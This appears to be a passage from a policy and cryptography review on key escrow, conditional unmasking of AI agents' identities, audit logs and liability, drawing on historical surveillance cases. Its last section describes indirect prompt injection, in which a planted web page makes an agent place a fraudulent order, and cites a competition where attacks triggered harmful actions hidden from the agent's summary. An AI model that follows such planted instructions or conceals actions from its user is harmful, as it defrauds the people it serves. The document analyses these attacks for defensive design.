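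The best argument for Clipper was that most calls at the time were unencrypted, so an escrowed telephone would have made them more private. The National Research Council accepted this but noted that escrow compared poorly with encryption that had no back door. A customer choosing between two secure telephones would be comparing those two kinds of encryption.

In 1996, the US administration offered to let private companies hold the escrowed keys. It also let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery," the new name for escrow. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on it. France supported the American proposal at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In 1997, the OECD declined to endorse escrow, and the European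 Commission rejected it, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven participants in the American debate, including former officials, executives and campaigners. They conclude that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers ended the policy. Only one interviewee, a former NSA technical director, doubted that industry had much influence, and none named Blaze's discovery as decisive.

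The interviews are good evidence of what persuaded the government, but weaker evidence that foreign customers would have refused escrow. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, recalled that nobody had examined that industry claim very closely. He thought escrow might have sold abroad if each country had held the keys for products used there.

### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues (1997), including Blaze and several founders of modern cryptography, studied what the police wanted from escrow and left its politics aside. The police wanted access to live calls and stored files at any hour, usually within two hours, and without the user's knowledge. Abelson and his colleagues argued that these requirements caused problems whatever the design.

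Their first objection was that escrow creates a second way into data that would otherwise have only one. Somebody has to keep the recovery keys secret for years but ready at all times, which exposes the keys to thieves and to employees who are greedy, ideological or open to blackmail. Each encrypted message also has to indicate who can recover its key, so an attacker can learn whom to target. Because the access is secret, the person whose data is read, who has the most reason to notice a mistake, doesn't know it happened.

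The second objection concerned scale. A recovery center might receive a request from any of more than 17,000 American police agencies. Within two hours, it would have to verify the officer and the court order, find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done. Anyone who stole an officer's signing key could forge requests for other keys, including keys that protected the recovery system itself.

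Abelson and colleagues also considered splitting the keys. They accepted that this reduces some risks, but estimated that splitting a key in half at least doubles the cost of holding it. The police would still need a system to reassemble the key quickly, and both that system and the reassembled key would be new targets.

A year later, the same group reissued the report as *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998) and described its main finding as "substantively unchallenged." Jim Dempsey, a campaigner, told Jarvis and Martin that the report had stopped the government from simply asking to be trusted. But Jarvis and Martin think technical arguments had little effect, because officials could agree that escrow was risky and still consider the risk worth taking.

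Most of the group came back together when American and British leaders revived the idea. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that escrow had become more dangerous, for three main reasons:

- Better security practice now conflicts with it. Many services use *forward secrecy*, which means that they delete each session's key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep a way of reading them. Many services also use one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it, so anyone who gets that key can forge messages as well as read them.
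- Complexity produces mistakes. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add the access feature to their products, and since the police would use it in secret, testing it would be difficult.
- The keys would be worth a great deal to a thief. Security engineers normally keep such keys offline or split them among several people, but the demand for rapid access makes both impractical.

"Keys Under Doormats" suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to government access. If Britain can demand access to an American company's messages, China can too, and someone would have to decide which governments deserve it. The paper also describes a trade-off that no design removes. If the police can look back over a year of data, so can a thief who gets into the system.

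### Wiretap systems that outsiders took over

For about ten months in 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the cellphones of around a hundred people in Greece. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the prime minister, the defense and foreign ministers, senior police and military officers, activists and journalists among the targets. The eavesdroppers planted software in four of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to switch on functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built for lawful wiretaps.

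Those functions came with an upgrade in 2003. Vodafone had never bought them, so it lacked the auditing features that went with them, as Abelson and colleagues explain in the 2015 report. Nobody noticed anything until some text messages failed to arrive. Ericsson's technicians investigated the fault for several weeks before they found the software and told Vodafone in early March 2005, according to an account quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006). On March 8, Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal. This ended the tapping but warned the eavesdroppers before the police could trace the telephones receiving the calls. A decade later, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens.

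Steven Bellovin draws a lesson about logging and procedure in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), and Diomidis Spinellis agrees in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that both were severely lacking. An issuer of agent credentials could make the same mistake if it installed software with an opener it didn't plan to use, because nobody would monitor a feature they didn't know was on.

Abelson and colleagues report that Telecom Italia employees, probably for money, apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and business leaders.

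In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies, including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires the companies to build in wiretap access. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen many customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. That information can show a foreign intelligence service which of its spies the FBI has discovered. The hackers also used ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the case is stronger evidence that spies seek wiretap records than that they get in through wiretap systems.

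By the end of 2024, American officials had counted at least nine carriers as victims. Key holders from a single industry would run a similar risk, because its companies buy similar equipment and attract the same attackers.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple has no key to most of a customer's online backups if the customer turns on an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection. In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered the company to provide access anyway, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. *The Washington Post* revealed the order in February. British law forbade Apple to confirm it, but two weeks later the company stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off.

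Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. In April, the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October, the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new order in September, this time only for British users.

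The case suggests that a designer may not be able to settle the question of escrow permanently. Apple had built a system without a key holder, and a government ordered it to create one. A maker of anonymous credentials for agents could receive the same kind of order, and its users might never hear about it. Apple had the resources to withdraw the feature and contest the order, but its British customers lost the protection whether or not any investigator was interested in them.

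### A remailer with a list of names

In 1993, Johan Helsingius, a Finnish programmer, set up anon.penet.fi, a free service that forwarded email and forum posts without the sender's address. The server replaced each address with a number and kept a table matching the two, so that replies could reach the sender. More than half a million people eventually used it.

In 1995, the Church of Scientology complained that a user had posted material taken from one of its computers. The Finnish police arrived with a warrant, and Helsingius persuaded them to accept the one address they wanted instead of the whole table. The following year, the church sought another user's identity in a copyright dispute, and a Finnish court ordered Helsingius to reveal it. He closed the service in August 1996, saying that Finnish law was unclear about how far he could protect his users.

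Helsingius alone held every name, in one country, with no encryption protecting the table from him and no rule about when he had to give a name up. The first disclosure was still narrow because he had the courage to bargain with the police, but a system for agents shouldn't depend on its administrator's courage.

### An anonymity service ordered to keep records

AN.ON, a German project run by two universities and a state data protection office, avoided that weakness. Its software, JAP, sent web traffic through a chain of relays called mixes. No single relay was supposed to have access to both a user's identity and the site they were visiting, and the project kept no records linking the two.

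In the summer of 2003, the Federal Criminal Police Office wanted to know who was visiting a particular website. A Frankfurt court ordered the project to record those visits. The developers added a recording function to the software without telling their users, and somebody found it in August while reading the published source code.

The project appealed, and a higher court suspended the order late that month. Within days, the police obtained a search warrant and collected the one record that the function had made. The higher court later ruled that the original order had been unlawful.

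When police first asked AN.ON for records, it had none to hand over, so a court ordered it to create some. The relays gave users little protection, because a single German order was enough to change how the system worked. Publishing the source code helped more, since it let an outsider discover the change within weeks. Three years later, Stefan Köpsell, who had worked on the project, and two colleagues proposed giving such networks a defined way to answer lawful requests, because they had seen a court force a change on a service that lacked one. Their scheme would require a threshold number of key holders to cooperate.

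### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Sites could check a name against the person's resident registration number, which works much like an American Social Security number. People could still post under a nickname, but the site or a verification company held their real identity. The rule first applied to portals with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000.

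The rule was meant to reduce abuse, but its measured effect was mixed. The Korea Communications Commission found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and only 0.9 percentage points less the next year. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behavior falling by as much as 30% overall. Most of that drop came from people who posted once or twice. The heaviest commenters, presumably the people the rule was meant to restrain, hardly changed their behavior.

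Identification also made it easier to pursue critics. In January 2009, prosecutors arrested a blogger known as Minerva, who had become famous for gloomy economic forecasts on the portal Daum, and charged him with spreading false information. A court acquitted him in April, after he had spent more than three months in jail.

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. They took the data of about 35 million users, including names, telephone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The real-name rule was not the only cause, since Cyworld had asked for real names before 2007, but it gave large sites a legal reason to keep collecting such data.

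In August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. They pointed out that users could move to foreign sites, that the rule discouraged lawful speech, and that stored identities could leak. They also thought the government had less intrusive options, such as tracing an offender's internet address after the harm and awarding damages to the victim.

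Both sides of the escrow debate can use this judgment. The court preferred to identify wrongdoers after they cause harm, which is what an opener does. But escrow, like the Korean rule, collects everybody's identity beforehand, including the great majority who will never harm anyone. Defenders of escrow have to argue that sealing the identities makes collecting them acceptable.

### Does the record apply to agents?

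One argument for treating identity escrow more leniently than Clipper is that a stolen key exposes less. A thief with a Clipper unit key could listen to a person's calls, whereas an opening key is useless without the sealed records, which the shops hold. Even with those records, the thief learns the name attached to an order but can't use the key to read the company's other messages.

The name can be the more sensitive part, though. Someone who copies a shop's database and steals the opening key can read the name in every sealed block and match it to the purchases in the shop's records. When a journalist's agent requests documents from a ministry, the ministry already has the requests and lacks only the journalist's name.

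Several of the old technical objections are weaker for escrowed agent identities. Abelson and colleagues wrote about police who wanted a key within two hours, but a shop with an unpaid bill can wait for weeks, so the key holders can keep their shares offline and examine each request properly. A court can usually notify the trading company, which can then watch for abuse in a way that the target of a secret wiretap can't. The forgery problem described in 2015 doesn't arise in a non-frameable scheme, because the opening key can't sign anything. An emergency procedure would bring back some of the old dangers, since key holders would have to act quickly and keep their shares within reach.

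The 1997 report also points out that stealing a certification authority's key lets a thief forge certificates, while stealing an escrow recovery agent's secrets may expose every customer. An escrowed credential carries both risks, which is another reason to separate the issuer from the opener.

The objection about forward secrecy applies in full, because a thief who steals an opening key can use it to identify last year's buyer just as a court can. The cryptography of identity also supports the objection about complexity. Specialists designed the group signature schemes that allowed paid confessions and false accusations, and those schemes came with security proofs, so ordinary developers will make more mistakes.

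He and colleagues defend China's system against the objections in the two expert reports. They argue that dividing the records between two agencies removes the single target, because a thief who breaks into one gets only half of the link. They say using separate institutions instead of new cryptography partly answers the objection about complexity. They admit that their design does not address the worry that building lawful access makes it normal and permanent.

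Splitting the records between two agencies protects against a single break-in or a single bribed clerk. It would have protected the users of penet.fi and made the SK Communications breach far less damaging. It gives less protection against an attacker like Salt Typhoon, which could copy the two agencies' records years apart. Key holders can refresh their shares to make earlier copies useless, but two agencies with fixed records would have to assign everyone a new reference number.

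A split also doesn't stop a government from ordering more access or finding new uses for it. Governments issued orders to AN.ON despite its relays and to Apple even though it didn't have the key, and South Korea extended its rule within two years. Escrow for agents may also be refused abroad, as Clipper was. A Brazilian company may not want to enroll its agents with an issuer whose opening keys are in Washington or Beijing, and its own government may object.

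### When disclosure worked

Defenders of escrow can reply that this history is a biased sample, because a breach that exposes 35 million people makes the news, while a company that hands over one name under a valid court order rarely does. He et al. argue that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides immunity rather than accountability.

Supporters of conditional de-anonymization can point to strong cases. In October 2019, American, British and South Korean authorities announced the results of an investigation into Welcome to Video, a site that sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are pseudonymous, but most customers had bought their coins from exchanges that had checked their identities. Investigators traced the payments to the exchanges and used legal process to get the names. Police in many countries arrested 337 people and rescued at least 23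 children, which deposits, insurance policies or blocked accounts could not have achieved.

A second case, the Twitter hack of July 2020, is closer to the license fraud. Hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others and used them to collect more than $100,000 in bitcoin from the public. Investigators traced payments among the people involved to accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange, where two suspects had verified their identities with their driver's licenses. Prosecutors announced charges sixteen days after the hack.

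Both investigations worked because an intermediary held the names and the law defined who could get them. This arrangement is dangerous because the intermediary can also read the names. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support workers abroad to copy the data of about 69,000 customers, including home addresses and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted the data to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money.

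Coinbase's identity records helped to catch the Twitter hackers, but innocent customers were harmed when bribed support workers later copied such records. The breach is a stronger argument against keeping readable files than against escrow. If Coinbase had encrypted the documents under keys held by independent bodies, the support workers would have copied nothing useful, and a court could still have obtained the two suspects' names. However, somebody must see the documents at enrollment, so the benefit depends on the issuer deleting its own copies afterward. Success in these cases also doesn't prove that escrow would catch a careful criminal, who would avoid exchanges that verify identity or buy someone else's verified account.

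The cases test different design choices:

| Case | What went wrong | Design choice it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's checksum, 1994 | A cheat could send a block that the police couldn't use | Whether the service can verify what the sealed block contains |
| Clipper's sales, 1993–1997 | Customers and foreign governments refused it | Whether people outside the key holders' country will accept them |
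| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | Outsiders switched on an unused wiretap feature | Whether to install an opener before anyone is ready to monitor it |
| Telecom Italia, 1996–2006 | Insiders apparently sold access | Whether one organization's staff can open a record alone |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | One group broke into many carriers and copied wiretap information | Whether the key holders' defenses are truly independent, and who can read the list of requests |
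| Apple in Britain, 2025 | A government secretly ordered access to a system that had no key holder | Whether the operator can refuse, and whether users will find out |
| penet.fi, 1995–1996 | One administrator held every name and had no clear rule for disclosure | Whether to keep a single readable list, and which law governs it |
| AN.ON, 2003 | A court ordered a service without records to start making them | Whether outsiders can inspect the software, and whether an appeal comes before disclosure |
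| South Korea's rule, 2007–2012 | The state identified everyone, widened the rule, and achieved little against the worst offenders | Which actions need a traceable identity at all |
| SK Communications, 2011 | Hackers took about 35 million people's data | Whether services store identities themselves |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Bribed workers copied identity documents | Whether the issuer keeps readable files after enrollment |

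## Making every unmasking visible and open to challenge

The Telecom Italia insiders apparently misused access that came with their jobs, and people who hold opening keys could do the same. Suppose a minister's aide wants to know whose agent has been collecting documents about the ministry, and the officials who run the opener owe the aide a favor. They have the legal power to open sealed records but no grounds for opening this one. The decryption works anyway and leaves the sealed block unchanged, so neither the journalist behind the agent nor the website that stored the block notices anything. He et al. call an over-reaching authority the central adversary of their design and say most work in the field gives it too little weight.

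The journalist needs evidence that the opening happened, from a source the officials don't control. A proof of correct opening doesn't help here, because officials acting in secret would never publish one.

### Separating the opener from the monitors

Daza and colleagues set out to make accountability mutual. A user has to answer for anonymous acts, the manager who can open signatures has to answer for every attempt to do so, and nobody can frame an honest party on either side. They get there by giving the power to open to the manager and the power to monitor openings to a separate group, the *guardians*. The building blocks are threshold encryption and short zero-knowledge proofs. In outline, an arrangement of this kind would handle the license fraud as follows:

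1. The agent seals the trading company's identity in two layers and proves that it did so correctly. Only the manager can remove the inner layer, and only a threshold of guardians can remove the outer one.
2. The manager signs a request to open the disputed order and posts it on a public record.
3. The guardians see the request and remove the outer layer. They learn nothing about the company, because they have no part of the manager's key.
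4. The manager removes the inner layer and gives the court the name with a proof.
5. The signed request stays on the record, where the company or a reporter can find it.

As in other non-frameable schemes, the manager can't blame an innocent company. The guardians or an angry customer also can't accuse the manager of an opening it never asked for, because they would have to forge its signature on a request. Requests remain as evidence even if the guardians refuse them, as they might if the manager asked for a hundred journalists' names.

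The scheme requires that enough guardians refuse to help off the record, and that users connect through anonymous channels so their network addresses don't identify them. If the public record is a blockchain, honest parties must add a minimum share of its blocks. The issuer must also be honest, and Daza and colleagues leave corrupt issuers to later research. This is a large assumption for agents, because a corrupt issuer can enroll companies that don't exist.

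Gentile's PhD thesis describes credentials that let auditors check whether the authority has unmasked a given credential's owner. *SeDe* (2023) splits the power to unmask blockchain users among several bodies and holds each accountable for its part.

### Marking suspects in secret and admitting it later

In *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, Kohlweiss and Miers (2015) take the view that nobody deserves the trust that ordinary group signatures require members to place in the opener. In their scheme, the authority decides at each enrolment whether a member will be traceable for the next period, perhaps a month. The member can't tell what the authority decided, but afterward the authority has to reveal which members it made traceable, and it can't lie about this.

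The scheme relies on a public key that anyone can disguise. In the toy example used for earlier openings, arithmetic is modulo 23, the generator is 2, and the authority's secret key of 7 gives the public key 13. The scheme adds a second public key, say 3, whose secret nobody is supposed to know.

1. When the trading company enrolls, the authority draws a random number, 4. To mark the company, it raises 2 and 13 to the fourth power and gets 16 and 18. To leave the company alone, it raises 2 and 3 to the fourth power and gets 16 and 12. It signs the resulting pair into the company's certificate.
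2. With numbers of realistic size, (16, 18) and (16, 12) both look random, so the company learns nothing from its pair.
3. The agent encrypts the identity 9 with whichever pair it has, using a random number of its own, 5. The marked pair gives the block (6, 4), and the unmarked pair gives (6, 1).
4. The authority computes 6^7, which leaves 3, and divides by it. The first block gives 9, the company's identity. The second gives 8, which means nothing.
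5. When the period ends, the authority reveals its 4. An unmarked company checks that 2^4 is 16 and that 3^4 leaves 12, which matches its pair.

An authority that had marked the company couldn't pass the last check, because only 4 turns 2 into 16, and 4 turns 3 into 12 rather than 18. If the authority refuses to reveal the number, the company can suspect that it was marked.

| | Everyone always traceable | Accountable tracing |
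|---|---|---|
| Whose signatures the authority can open | Every member's | Those of members it marked, from the day it marked them |
| What members can find out | Nothing about whether anyone opened their signatures | Whether the authority marked them, once the period is over |
| What a stolen opening key exposes | All stored signatures | Signatures by marked members |
| Size of one signature | 288 bytes for BBS at current strength | 11 to 45 kilobytes |

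At those sizes, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would produce 11 to 45 megabytes of signatures. Kohlweiss and Miers call the scheme mostly a proof of concept and warn that it detects abuse only afterward, so an attacker who controls the authority can read everything the authority marked until somebody notices. They recommend the scheme only where the alternative is unaccountable escrow or no protection at all.

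The license fraud poses a more basic difficulty, because the thief placed the order before anyone suspected the company, and the authority would have had no reason to mark it. Kohlweiss and Miers compare their basic scheme to putting a GPS tracker on a car, which records only where the car goes next. They also sketch an extension that lets the authority open a suspect's earlier signatures. At every renewal, each member hands over part of its own escrow key in encrypted form, and the authority asks the member to decrypt a disguised value. For a suspect, that value is the stored key part, and for everyone else it is a dummy. Members can't tell which one they are decrypting.

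This works only if the suspect renews the credential. Kohlweiss and Miers expect most suspects to do so, reasoning that anyone cautious enough not to renew would already be using a system without escrow. That is plausible for someone who pays a monthly phone bill, but much less plausible for a thief who resold the codes overnight and no longer needs the credential. Accountable tracing is therefore better suited to surveilling known suspects than to helping victims identify a defendant.

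Later work also limits what the authority learns about people under suspicion. Kohlweiss, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen describe an anonymous electronic cash system with a secret watchlist that a judge approves. Even a malicious authority learns only the result of comparing a user's data with the list.

### A police force, a judge and a privacy organization

Governments are about to issue anonymous credentials to whole populations, and Mishra and colleagues worry about people who lend them out. An adult could go online and sell teenagers anonymous proofs of being over 18, and nobody could trace the seller. They fear governments will respond by choosing credentials with weaker privacy, so they offer a traceable version as the better compromise.

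They use a *cryptographic forensic trail*, or CFT, a freshly randomized encryption of the user's identity that goes with every use of the credential. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026), the police need probable cause and must persuade a judge to issue a warrant. The police, the judge and one or more privacy organizations then run a joint protocol that decrypts only the trails the warrant covers.

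The privacy organization is the safeguard against collusion between the other two. It sees requests as they arrive because it takes part in the decryption, and it can block further use. But it may recognize misuse only from a pattern, such as a fifth warrant in a month aimed at reporters, after it has already helped with the first four. It also needs staff who can read a warrant critically, and money that doesn't come from the ministry whose requests it reviews.

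Bryan Ford, who criticized Chaum's PrivaTegrity in 2016, co-wrote the 2026 CFT scheme. He has not necessarily changed his mind, since CFT starts from a warrant rather than the operators' own judgment of what is evil.

In a prototype, producing the trail increased the computation a user's device does to show a credential by 13 to 16%. For an agent that shows its credential 1,000 times a day, the extra work equals 130 to 160 more showings, which is unlikely to matter on a server. This figure doesn't include opening a trail, which involves a police force, a judge and a charity and will take an amount of time that depends mostly on how quickly those people act.

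### A public log of openings

Instead of relying on one organization to watch, key holders can refuse to act until a request is in a log that everyone can inspect. Website certificates already work in a similar way. Browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with a proof that a public log contains it, so a corrupt certificate authority can't issue a fake one unnoticed. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, analyze the same idea for decryption:

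1. An investigator records a request in the log, identifying the sealed block to open.
2. The log's operator supplies two proofs. One shows that the log contains the request, and the other that the log still contains everything it held when the key holder last looked.
3. Each key holder checks both proofs and, if they are valid, uses its share of the key.
4. The trading company inspects the log and looks for its own sealed blocks. If the operator denies it access or shows it inconsistent data, it should assume that somebody has opened them.

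The log is a *Merkle tree*. Its operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the *root*, remains. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies one neighboring hash for each level of the tree, and anyone can check the proof without having to trust the operator. For a log with a million entries, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

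Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to prove the main guarantee. If anyone other than its owner learns a sealed secret, the owner will find the request in the log, provided the owner can get valid data from it. The guarantee assumes that the key holders follow the procedure.

Emergencies complicate the rule that a complete request must come first. *VAMS* (2018), a design for auditing access to confidential data, points out that officials authorize urgent requests orally and do the paperwork later, so a system can't block every request that lacks paperwork. VAMS instead relies on signed requests as evidence for deciding who is liable. During an attack on a hospital, the investigator could sign a log entry reading "emergency, judge's order to follow." If no order appeared within two days, anyone reading the log could see that it was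 missing.

The log also can't show whether a request was justified. The officials helping the minister's aide could write "suspected fraud" next to the journalist's sealed block, and every proof would still be valid. Somebody has to compare the log entries with court files, and the journalist needs a court that can order the officials to delete the name and punish them for the request. That court can start from the signed request and date in the log.

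### What a log gives away

A complete public log would tip off criminals. The license thief's agent could keep a copy of each sealed block it sent, check the log every minute, and empty the bank account as soon as one appeared. Human suspects would rarely check that often, but software can do it with a few lines of code. Foreign spies could also use the log to learn which police forces are asking for names and when, information that Salt Typhoon had to break into telephone companies to get. Even a log without names can reveal too much. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, notes that its log shows when and how often users restore their data, which a company may prefer to keep private.

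Wagner and colleagues designed an anonymity network with what they call a *translucent ledger*. It gives the public an overview of requests and decisions as they happen, and releases the details, including each request's justification, after a delay. Users can then spot patterns of abuse and leave the network. An agency that abuses its access should also lose it, visibly to users.

A designer can enforce the delay with a hash. On the day of the request, the key holders publish in the log a fingerprint computed from the full entry and a random number. This commits them to the entry's contents without revealing them. Ninety days later they publish the entry and the random number, and anyone can check that these produce the same fingerprint. If they publish nothing, anyone can see from the log that the entry is overdue. A judge could extend the delay for a long investigation, but should have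 to sign an extension that also appears in the log, because a temporary secret can otherwise easily become permanent.

The same entry can serve as delayed notice. The law may require officials to tell a principal about an opening, but a principal who can search the log doesn't have to rely on them to do so. In China's system, which keeps two separate logs and sends no notice, only the legal authority could tell the person.

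Many companies publish yearly counts of government requests, but customers cannot verify them. Kohlweiss and Miers show how to make such counts provable. If the authority puts every member's disguised key in a public ledger, it can prove in zero knowledge that it marked fewer than, say, 1% of them under orders that forbid disclosure, without revealing which ones. Counts are good at exposing mass surveillance, because everyone can see a jump from 40 openings a year to 4,000. They are poor at exposing a single abuse, such as the minister's aide getting the journalist's name, because it only raises the count from 40 to 41.

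| What the authority publishes | What it reveals | What an investigation may need to hide |
|---|---|---|
| The full request, at once | Who asked, why, and which sealed block they wanted | Nearly all of it, until the police have frozen the money and copied the records |
| A fingerprint at once, the full request later | That an opening is under way, and the rest after the delay | The timing, if requests are so rare that a suspect could guess |
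| A notice to the principal alone | The opening, to the person best placed to spot a mistake | The opening itself, until warning the suspect can do no harm |
| Yearly counts | The scale of openings | Very little, unless an issuer has only a few customers |

These measures work best together. The principal can contest a single opening, and outsiders can judge the total.

### Openings outside the log

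Every log described here works only if key holders refuse to act without an entry. If two of three holders secretly combine their shares to open the journalist's sealed block, no request appears in any log, no fingerprint becomes overdue, and the yearly count stays at 40. In the scheme of Daza and colleagues, the manager and a threshold number of guardians could do this. In the CFT scheme, every body whose share is required for decryption would have to take part.

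Accountable tracing has no shares to combine, but its setup has a similar weakness. The scheme is safe only if nobody knows the secret behind the second public key, which in the toy example is 8. An authority that kept that secret could open every "unmarked" member's signatures and still prove that it had marked nobody.

Special hardware makes private collusion harder. Cheval and colleagues suggest that a key holder could be a simple automatic process running on a security chip. It would store only its share of the decryption key, a signing key and the last root it received. The organization that owns the chip can't read the share, so it can't hand it over, and the chip uses the share only with valid proofs from the log. Outsiders can request *attestation*, a signed statement of which software the chip is running. This design shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever can change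 its software. It also fails if the holders created their shares elsewhere and kept copies, so the chips should generate the shares themselves. When a chip breaks, the others must create a replacement share without any person seeing it.

An official could still fool the chip by feeding it a private copy of the log that includes the request, while showing the public another copy without it. Both would pass the chip's checks. *SafetyPin* suggests that users name outside auditors, such as Let's Encrypt, and that the hardware act only if those auditors have signed the latest root. The official would then need the auditors' help, and honest auditors would refuse to sign two conflicting versions. However, requiring outside signatures also gives one more body the power to hold up a lawful opening. Cheval and colleagues add a check that the company can make itself. The company sends the chip a random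 number, the chip signs that number together with the last root it saw, and the company compares that root with the public log.

A more radical approach would do without key holders. In *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues propose *witness encryption*, which encrypts data under a condition that a computer can check. Anyone with a proof that the condition holds can decrypt the data. If the condition is that a blockchain contains an approved request, there are no key holders who could secretly combine their shares to decrypt it. But a computer can check only that a judge's key signed the approval, not that the judge had good reason to sign. Someone who controlled enough of the blockchain could also write a false approval into it. General-purpose witness encryption has also been far too slow for everyday use.

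Courts can make secret unmaskings less useful by refusing to hear evidence based on a name unless the log contains a matching request. *A Call for Reciprocal Negotiated Accountability* (Hardman, 2021) similarly proposes embedding the legal conditions for decryption in the text of encrypted messages, so that nobody can use a message as evidence without also showing the conditions. Such a rule would deter a police force that wants a conviction, but it would not protect a journalist from a minister's aide who has no intention of going to court.

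## From an opened name to the party responsible

A lawful opening establishes that someone used a credential enrolled to a particular principal for a particular act. In the license fraud, the court learns that someone used the trading company's credential to sign the $8,000 order. It doesn't learn whether anyone at the company meant to cheat the shop, whether the company controlled its agent that night, or whether it is legally liable. Chan and colleagues compare tying an agent to a legal identity with putting a license plate on a car. Police can trace the plate to the registered owner, but a friend or a thief may have been driving.

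### From the shop's record to a defendant

Suppose the order arrives at 2:14 on a Tuesday morning. The shop saves the order's exact text, the group signature, the sealed block and the proof that nobody has canceled the credential. When the bill goes unpaid, a court-ordered opening identifies the trading company, and the shop sues. The company's director replies that nobody there ordered any software.

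To win, the shop needs four links to hold:

| Link | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act to agent | The signed order, and delivery records showing where the codes went | The harm happened outside any signed call |
| Agent to credential | Proof that the signing key belonged to a credential valid at that minute | A thief had the key, or several sub-agents shared it |
| Credential to principal | The opening, its proof and the enrolment file | The principal is a shell company, or a person standing in for somebody else |
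| Principal to liability | Instructions, spending limits, payments, and the law of contract or fraud | An outsider hijacked the agent, or an employee exceeded their authority |

The first link covers only signed calls. He et al. concede that harm outside those calls can be tied to an agent only through conventional evidence. If the same agent also crashed the shop's website, the signature on the order wouldn't prove it.

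The evidence needed for the last link depends on the claim. To collect the bill, the shop only has to show that the order bound the company, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an identity tied to an agent could be evidence of that. The company is unlikely to avoid the bill by blaming the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A fraud conviction would require evidence that a person intended not to pay, which no sealed record contains.

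### Stolen keys

A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like one made by the key's owner. Non-frameability doesn't protect the company here, because it covers only members whose keys nobody else has obtained. He et al. put key theft outside the scope of their design.

The outcome then depends on when the company canceled its credential. If it did so on Monday, the shop should have refused Tuesday's order. If the company reported a theft only after the bill came, the court has to decide whether to believe it, since a buyer who regrets an order has a motive to claim theft. A thief can also backdate a new order to before the cancellation. If an independent time-stamping service signed a fingerprint of each large order on arrival, the court could tell whether the order had been backdated.

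The company can make the key harder to steal by generating it inside a security chip that never releases it. But malicious software on the same computer may still be able to request a signature from the chip.

American law limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 and makes the card issuer prove that a disputed purchase was authorized. A similar rule for AI agents would protect small companies that use them, but it would also move the losses to credential issuers, which would probably raise their fees or turn risky customers away.

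### Agents that obey somebody else

An attacker can misuse the company's agent without access to its key. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent reads and follows them. For example, instructions planted on a supplier's page might direct the agent to buy $8,000 of licenses and send the codes to a new address. The agent signs the order with its own key, on its own machine, under a valid credential. The first three links hold even though nobody at the company wanted the licenses.

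*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held to measure how often such attacks work. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. In one of these, a fake marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

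Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once against the most resistant model after about 140 tries. Real attackers should do worse than the participants, who could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Newer models have come out since, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

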